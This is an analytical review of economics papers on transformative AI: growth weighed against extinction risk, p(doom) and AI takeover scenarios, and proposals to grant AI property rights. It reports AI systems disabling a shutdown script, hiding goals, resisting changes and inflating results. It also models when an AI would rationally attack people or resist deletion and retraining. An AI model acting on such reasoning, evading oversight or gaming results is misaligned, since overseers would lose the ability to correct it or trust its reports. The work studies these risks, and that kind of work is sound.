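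Thompson's other argument has the same weakness. People could refuse to produce more than they need until the AI pays in advance, but this works only if the AI wants what they make. Thompson thinks it would, because AI has better things to do than mine zinc, his running example. Kulveit disputes this kind of reasoning in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. If AI can start another copy of itself, having people do a job saves it only the cost of that copy. In theory, trade could still be worthwhile with human wages 10,000 times below the minimum wage, but small frictions, such as people's slowness, could make hiring them pointless.

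In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI lineages can spend resources on serving people, who then help restore them after a failure, or on their own ability to recover. The better they can restore themselves, the less they gain by serving people, and beyond a threshold they gain nothing. They also gain less as the number of AI systems grows, because people's limited capacity to help is divided among more of them.

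On balance, Assadi's argument is more useful for an economy with full automation, since it doesn't require people to be productive. It gives AI systems a reason not to single people out, but much less reason to avoid rules that apply to everybody. If AI systems controlled the government, they could impose a steep land tax on all owners. They wouldn't need to fear the precedent, but a family whose house stood where a data center could go would be unable to afford the tax. Market prices could also make land unaffordable without any new law, as in Korinek's model, once AI outbids people for land and energy.

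## Jones, Growiec and Prettner: growth weighed against loss of control

An economy in which AI owns the capital can leave people with nothing, and none of the models so far weighs that danger against the benefits of growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; final version published 2024) does so for the most extreme case, in which AI either makes everyone much richer or kills everyone. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

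### Jones's gamble

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a small chance of ending humanity. People should keep using it as long as

growth rate > yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life

The last term is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each per year, so the term is about 6. At a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 6% and the gamble is worth taking. At 2%, the right side is 12% and people should never start.

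As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so even at a 1% risk they should stop once the value reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Jones uses the standard formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ū + log c when η is 1

where c is consumption and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. The parameter η is the same one that appears in Korinek and Suh's formula for consumption growth, and here it also measures risk aversion. When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When η is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become.

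With η at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With η at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. Jones chose the yearly risks of 1% and 2% only as examples.

Jones's formula implies that poorer people should accept more risk for the same growth. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while the average American would accept 1.7%.

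In his second model, people face the whole extinction risk once, when they adopt AI. They should adopt it if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

where welfare adds up everyone's future utility, discounted over time. Growth is 2% without AI. The table shows the highest acceptable risk.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
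|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption is worth only slightly more than fast growth. Longer lives are different because they give people more of what extinction would take away, which is years of life. Halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might accept a large risk of extinction for that.

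Jones represents every way of losing control as a single probability of extinction. If humanity survives, people receive all the extra consumption, as the control premise requires. His formulas also allow a milder case he doesn't consider, in which AI raises growth to 10% and nobody dies, but AI systems keep a constant share of what people would otherwise have consumed. As an illustration, with η at 2, people would be better off without AI if that share were above two thirds. With η at 1, they would accept losing 98%. If AI systems kept half and η were 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%.

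Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all these figures. He also leaves out safety research, which might make it worth waiting until the risk has fallen.

### Four probabilities

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four steps:

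- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over, so that AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals are misaligned when it takes over.
- p₄ is the probability that goals which were aligned at first go wrong later and stay wrong.

Doom, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, then has the probability

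p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner use "corrigible" to describe AI that avoids the last problem. AI researchers normally use the word for AI that lets people correct it. Nobody can correct an AI after it takes over, so in Growiec and Prettner's sense a corrigible AI must correct its own goals as it learns more, and keep them intact while it improves itself.

They found no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they picked values that reproduce well-known guesses of p(doom). The table below shows three of their examples. Its last two columns follow from their tree, in which growth explodes only after a takeover.

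| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Growth explodes | Growth explodes and people flourish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 19% | 25% | 6% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 20% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 15% | 80% | 65% |

The values of p(doom) are similar, but explosive growth ends badly for people three times out of four in the top row and well four times out of five in the bottom row.

Growiec and Prettner describe five ways for a takeover to go wrong:

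- The AI doesn't care about people and uses all resources for something else.
- It provides most of what people want but leaves out something they need to survive, such as fresh water.
- It counts something deadly as consumption, such as an addictive new drug.
- It fails to notice or limit dangerous side effects of growth, which build up over time.
- It stops working after people have come to depend on machines that they can't run themselves.

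### The same growth with different consumption

The first of these failures shows most clearly how little growth depends on human welfare. Growiec and Prettner use the same division between physical capital and cognitive work as in their model with Szkróbka. After full automation, their economy is an AK economy. An aligned AI system chooses consumption C over time to

maximize ∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, where capital grows by Y − C − δK

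As in Korinek and Suh's model, δ is the depreciation rate and ρ is the discount rate. An AI system indifferent to people solves the same problem with C† in place of C, where C† is any good that the AI values and people don't (paperclips, in the standard example).

Both AI systems have the same technology and the same reasons to save, so they make the same investments and output follows the same path. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, output grows 18% a year and 44% of it goes to consumption. If output starts at 100, after twenty years it reaches about 3,660, of which about 1,610 is consumed. People consume all of that 1,610 under the aligned system and none of it under the indifferent one. Their deaths don't slow growth, because production no longer requires them.

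Growth could even be faster under the indifferent system. If it were perfectly patient (ρ = 0), it would save more, and output would grow 20% a year instead of 18%.

A small amount of concern for people could make a large difference. Suppose an AI system's goals put 1% of the weight on human consumption and 99% on paperclips. With η at 2, it would give people about 9% of all consumption, because the first units of either good are worth the most to it. If people survived the initial 91% cut, their consumption would pass its starting level after about 13 years. This assumes that the AI system understands what people need. If it overlooked fresh water, people would die regardless of the weight it put on their consumption.

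In the good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", people have also lost control of the AI. They receive its output but can't redirect or stop it. People can therefore still be well off when part of the control premise fails, as long as the AI has the right goals when it takes over and keeps them.

The right goals are hard to identify even for AI that aims to help people flourish, and three possible goals would each disappoint many people. An AI system that maximized total utility might aim for an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximized average utility might aim for a small population, which it could reach through birth control or killing. One that maximized only the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everybody consumed the same amount.

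### How much risk a planner would accept

Like *GATE*, Growiec and Prettner's calculation uses a benevolent planner. The planner compares growth without a takeover, at roughly the historical rate of 1.75% a year, with growth after a takeover. They expect that once hardware can do all the work, the economy will grow about as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20% to 30% a year.

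The table shows the highest chance of immediate extinction that the planner would accept for growth of 30%.

| η | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Growiec and Prettner consider an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% realistic, which gives 0.28%. With those values, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 1%, the minimum would be 613 years. If the yearly danger kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI. They add that the real decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads who mind such risks much less than most people do.

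When η is 2, these cutoffs are thousands of times lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. They set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper.

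Using Jones's value of life in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, an illustrative calculation that appears in neither paper. Growiec and Prettner quote p(doom) estimates of roughly 10% to 25% from the heads of leading AI companies. A planner who believed those estimates would immediately refuse the gamble if the acceptable risk were 0.28%, but would face a close decision if it were 16%.

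Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe, assuming that society can't stop its development. They do this only for η = 1, where people tolerate risk relatively well and the value of life, about 11 years of consumption, is much closer to Jones's. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is 98% at a discount rate of 1% and 81% at a rate of 5%. These sacrifices are less absurd than they sound, because at 30% growth, people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years.

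Even if p₃ and p₄ were only 1% each, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. The gap is so wide that they seem right that spending is too low. But the planner is paying for a guarantee, and no such guarantee is available. To decide how much to spend, a government would also need to know how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

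### Does a growth explosion require a takeover?

If Growiec and Prettner are right, people can't have both explosive growth and control. Production depends on the work of running companies, governments and armies. If people keep doing that work, they eventually limit how fast the rest of the economy can grow. Growth can therefore explode only if AI makes these decisions too, which Growiec and Prettner equate with a takeover. They expect competition to push firms to hand decisions to AI, since firms with slow human managers lose to firms without them. They also expect the change to be permanent, because AI's abilities grow faster than people's.

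The bottleneck would eventually limit growth, but perhaps not for a long time. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of one third, unlimited machine input can raise output up to a thousandfold if people keep 1% of all tasks, which takes 26 years at 30% annual growth. If people keep 0.1% of tasks, output can rise about 32,000-fold, which takes about 40 years. These illustrative figures assume that everyone moves into the remaining human work. If only a few people could do it, growth would reach the limit sooner. Even so, people could perhaps keep the most important decisions through decades of explosive growth.

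A second gap in the argument is that people could let AI make decisions and still be able to interfere with them. Shareholders let managers run a company but can still dismiss them. Owners might likewise delegate every decision to AI but keep the power to take back that authority. AI would then do all the work needed for production, which would never have to wait for people. They could still redirect or stop the AI. The question does not arise in *GATE*, because its planner makes every decision instantly.

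Suppose an AI system does a project in 100 steps of one minute each. If a person has to spend an hour approving each step, the project takes more than 100 hours instead of 100 minutes, and faster AI barely helps. If the person reviews a record of the work while the AI continues, the project still takes 100 minutes, but the person may discover a disastrous mistake days after the project is finished.

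Revocable delegation therefore works only if people can notice a problem and act before the damage becomes permanent. If AI systems work a hundred times as fast as people, a month-long investigation gives the AI systems more than eight years of working time. Reviewers, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, must also be able to understand what the AI has done, and the AI must not disable the controls. OpenAI's o3 disabled a shutdown script in most of Schlatter and co-authors' runs.

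People must also be able to stop AI without causing a disaster. Growiec and Prettner's fifth failure, in which the AI stops working, would be just as deadly if people had switched it off themselves. Owners would need a replacement ready, or a way to shut down one part of the economy at a time.

Growiec and Prettner have to assume either that oversight is useful only if it comes before each decision, or that people will eventually lose the power to revoke. People could lose that power through competition if firms made more money by removing their off switches, though a law that applied to every firm would remove that advantage, at least within one country. They could also lose it gradually as AI acquired more of the capital, without anyone deciding to give it up.

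Their model supports the claim that explosive growth eventually requires AI to make high-level decisions, but it doesn't establish that people must lose the power to overrule those decisions. The second claim is a forecast about competition, AI's goals and human attention. It may well prove right, but it isn't true by definition under full automation, so their tree should include a branch with explosive growth and no takeover.

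A branch in which AI speeds up growth under human control would make a takeover less attractive. Growiec and Prettner expect transformative AI to speed up growth even if it never takes over, but their welfare calculation uses 1.75% growth for that case. If AI under human control could deliver 10% growth instead, the acceptable extinction risk from a takeover falls from 0.28% to 0.10% in an illustrative recalculation of their preferred case, and from 45% to 32% with η at 1.

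### What interest rates reveal

Investors' beliefs about AI might show up in how much they save. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer soon, and no reason if they expect to be dead. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) conclude that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise in both cases.

Their basic formula is

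r = ρ + η × g

where r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth in consumption. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. An interest rate of 12% could therefore mean that investors expect 11% growth, or that they expect 1% growth and a 10% chance each year that everyone dies.

Chow and colleagues list several exceptions. Uncertainty about future consumption makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. If new products keep extra money useful, or if people care only about keeping up with their neighbors, faster growth may not raise rates at all, though the danger of extinction still would.

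Their two cases leave out another exception, partial loss of control. Suppose people expect to survive but to become poorer, with their consumption falling 2% a year as AI takes over more of the economy. The formula then gives an interest rate of −1%, because people would save for a poorer future. If they also expected AI to seize their savings, they would have less reason to save and the rate would go back up.

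In January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that markets either expected transformative AI to be decades away or were badly underestimating it.

Later evidence goes against the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

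In a simple version of the theory, this means that an average release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. The extreme outcome could be extinction or limitless abundance, and we can't tell which from bond prices because an extra dollar is worthless in both. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations consistent with faster growth. AI profits may go to rich households that save most of their income, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to lose out, or faster growth may make government debt safer. Their data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

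Expectations about who will control AI labor can affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that the share of AI labor each household controls will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. A later paper by Maresca, as quoted by Blockworks, instead finds that the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

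Households in the first of these papers have a reason to race for AI labor only if they expect to control it. If they expected AI to keep its own earnings, they would gain nothing by competing. Chow and colleagues' result does not depend on that expectation, so a rise in interest rates would be weak evidence that investors trusted people to stay in control.

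## Salib and Goldstein: growth when AI labor has no legal rights

Households have a reason to compete for AI labor only if the AI will work well for whoever owns it. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, doubt that it would. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that treating capable AI as property makes violent conflict likely, and in a Windfall Trust post, *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, that doing so would also slow growth.

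Under present law, an AI system belongs to its developer like any other software. It can't own what it earns, make an enforceable contract or refuse work, and its owner may reprogram or delete it. Salib and Goldstein would give capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. This would deliberately end two parts of the control premise, since owners would no longer receive all the returns or be able to redirect and stop the AI at will.

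### Four costs of unfree labor

The growth argument concerns AI that matches people in intelligence and planning but is partly misaligned. Salib and Goldstein compare its position with slavery, serfdom and other systems of forced work, and expect four costs:

- **Effort.** Workers who keep nothing have reason to do as little as they can.
- **Innovation.** An inventor gains nothing from a discovery that belongs to someone else.
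- **Allocation.** OpenAI is unlikely to let its best models work for Anthropic, even if they would be more useful there. Unpaid AI also sees no wages that would tell it where its work is worth most.
- **Accountability.** Nobody can sue or fine an AI system that owns nothing, so the law can influence it only through a human.

Low effort is the most direct problem for growth models, because it has the same effect as a higher diverted fraction, d. The allocation argument seems weaker, because the owner of a machine can rent it to the highest bidder, and the rent carries much the same information as a wage. Owners also have good reason to want their AI to invent things, so the innovation problem is largely a problem of low effort too.

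The Windfall Trust post uses historical evidence. It cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%. It also cites Kornai's finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. On Soviet farms, about 3% of the sown land stayed in private hands and, according to the post, produced 40% to 60% of the country's food.

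Serfdom is the closest of these parallels. Nobody owned East German workers, and their low output may have been due more to central planning than to forced work. The Soviet comparison measures output per acre, not per hour, and people presumably put far more work into their own plots than into the collective's fields. This difference supports the point about effort, but it also means the comparison exaggerates how much output would rise if all the land were private.

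The Russian figure is also a one-time gain. If freeing AI raised output by 18% once and AI systems then kept half of all output, people would have 59% of what they had before. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires permanently faster growth. Freeing AI would produce that in an AK economy, where a constant loss of effort lowers the growth rate.

Salib and Goldstein accept that forced labor was often very profitable for the people who controlled it. Much of the loss fell on the workers. So if people owned all the AI and cared only about their own income, this history would be a poor guide to whether they should give any of it up.

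### Training is not the same as coercion

AI developers can at least partly change what their systems want, which landlords could not do with serfs, though they could threaten them. If training can make AI work hard, rewards may be unnecessary. OpenAI's agents already do a great deal of research work without pay, and they don't get tired.

Salib and Goldstein answer that nobody knows how to train AI reliably to want what people want, and they point to models that have hidden their goals or resisted changes to them. They also argue that force would be a bad substitute, because watching and punishing AI would be harder and more expensive than watching and punishing people, the companies doing it would have the wrong incentives, and no overseer would know enough to put every system to its best use. These arguments are stronger against punishment than against training, which might produce diligent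 AI long before it produces AI that shares all our goals.

A lack of reward also doesn't explain all bad work. The models that inflated their results in Epoch AI's research test were probably not holding back because they were unpaid. A paid model would still have a reason to fake its results, as paid human workers sometimes do.

The growth argument therefore holds only if AI has goals that developers can't train away and its effort depends on what it gets to keep. An experiment could test for this directly by offering a model computing time to use as it likes and measuring whether its work improves.

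*Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that if training did succeed, people would lose little by letting AI own its labor, since aligned AI could donate its income to them. But then AI would not need rights to make it work hard, and people would be living on gifts they had no power to demand.

### The conflict game

The safety argument starts from a game with one human player and one AI player. An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering people. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

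| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

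A right not to be deleted can help only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, because the AI must get more than 1,000 for obeying and people must get more than 3,000 for making it work. With 5,000, for example, the AI can have 1,500 and people 3,500. People would also be tempted to repeal such a right, because they lose something whenever they honor it.

Contracts are different because both sides gain. Courts can enforce small bargains, although they couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, since no court would be left after a breach. People might give the AI some computing time for its own projects in return for a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Mutual attack is still a stable outcome if each side expects it, so Salib and Goldstein also value rights because they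 signal that people intend to trade.

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that future trades are worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required, but it can also make any number of trades insufficient. If the AI values each trade 1% less than the one before, trading forever is worth only 300, compared with 5,000 from seizure, so it should attack. An AI system that could earn 25% a year on the 5,000 it seized would need to gain 1,250 a year from trade to prefer trading, or less if those gains were growing. Explosive growth therefore makes seizure more attractive, as it does in Thompson's model.

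In *44* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Salib concedes another weakness. If both sides can foresee when trade will stop being worthwhile, they will expect a war then, so each has a reason to start it now.

But war destroys resources even without trade. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys a fifth of all resources. Each side can then expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

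### Would AI gain from trading with people?

Salib and Goldstein base their hopes for lasting trade on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than others would. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

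An AI system that wants to find prime numbers might prefer to pay people to look after its servers, even if it is better than people at everything. If it is short of chips, computing time spent steering repair robots is time it can't spend finding primes. It could pay people with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula. The better it gets at finding primes, the more it gains by leaving repairs to others, which is Restrepo's wage rule seen from the employer's side.

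The result depends on which resource the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also sets no minimum for wages, because under Restrepo's rule they can't exceed the value of the computing power that a person's work saves. In the interview with Filan, Salib agrees that wages could fall below what people need to survive, and that explaining a job to a person could take the AI more work than the person would save it.

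Models of full automation give AI and people even less reason to trade. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines and people become interchangeable once labor is no longer scarce, so neither has a comparative advantage. AI that owned the capital would earn just as much if people disappeared. It might still want to buy land or minerals from people, but Salib and Goldstein note that this reason for peace lasts only until AI owns those resources. Their safety argument works best in an economy that still needs human work, where growth is slower.

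### What people would give up

One objection to AI property rights is that AI systems would end up owning most things. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI came to consume half of all resources, faster growth would eventually make output more than twice what it would have been without those rights, so people would be better off with their half.

This works if the human share stays at half, but it may not if AI keeps half of what people's machines earn each year and invests it. The illustration below uses the earlier AK economy, where the saving rate times A is 30% and depreciation is 5%. The link between how much AI keeps and how much it diverts is invented.

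| Share of earnings AI keeps | Capacity AI diverts | Initial output | Initial human income | Growth of human-held capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| 0% | 40% | 60 | 60 | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 72 | 17% |
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 10% |

Standard growth models assume full human ownership and full effort, as in the top row. If effort depends on reward, that combination isn't possible, and the highest income people can get in this example is 72. A model that assumes both would overstate human income from the start, and by more every year. Its estimate of total output could still be about right, because AI that keeps half its earnings works at full capacity.

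People gain by giving up 10%, because they get much more work in return, but they lose overall by giving up 50%. Total output in the bottom row is more than twice that in the second row within two years, as Salib and Goldstein predict, and over twelve times as high after twenty years if AI saves as people do. But by then, people have only about half the income they would have had without AI rights.

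Taxes could reverse this. The Windfall Trust post proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them. In the twentieth year, a tax of about 5% on AI income would be enough to make people better off than they are in the second row. The government would have to collect it from AI systems that held 92% of the capital.

The tax also can't be so high that it removes AI's incentive to work. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become meaningless, even though those companies can't vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from trade. They also suggest giving developers a share of what their AI earns, to preserve the incentive to build it, and the same limit applies to that share.

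AI could use its earnings to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think rights make little difference for AI that people can easily control, or for AI so strong that it needs nothing from people. They think rights matter for AI in between, which might use its income to become that strong. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence, and requirements to report how the AI uses computing power. An AI that owned property could be fined, and penalties would depend on how much a violation helped it gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

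Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI the right to copy itself freely or to improve itself without human oversight, because a sudden gain in power could end the peace. Restricting copies would also keep AI labor scarce and better paid. If anyone could run unlimited copies of a capable system, most of the income would go to whoever owned the chips, as in Growiec and colleagues' model, and the AI would have little reward to work for. But in the models from *GATE* onward, explosive growth comes from AI labor multiplying quickly and improving its own software, so these restrictions could prevent much of the growth that AI rights are supposed to bring.
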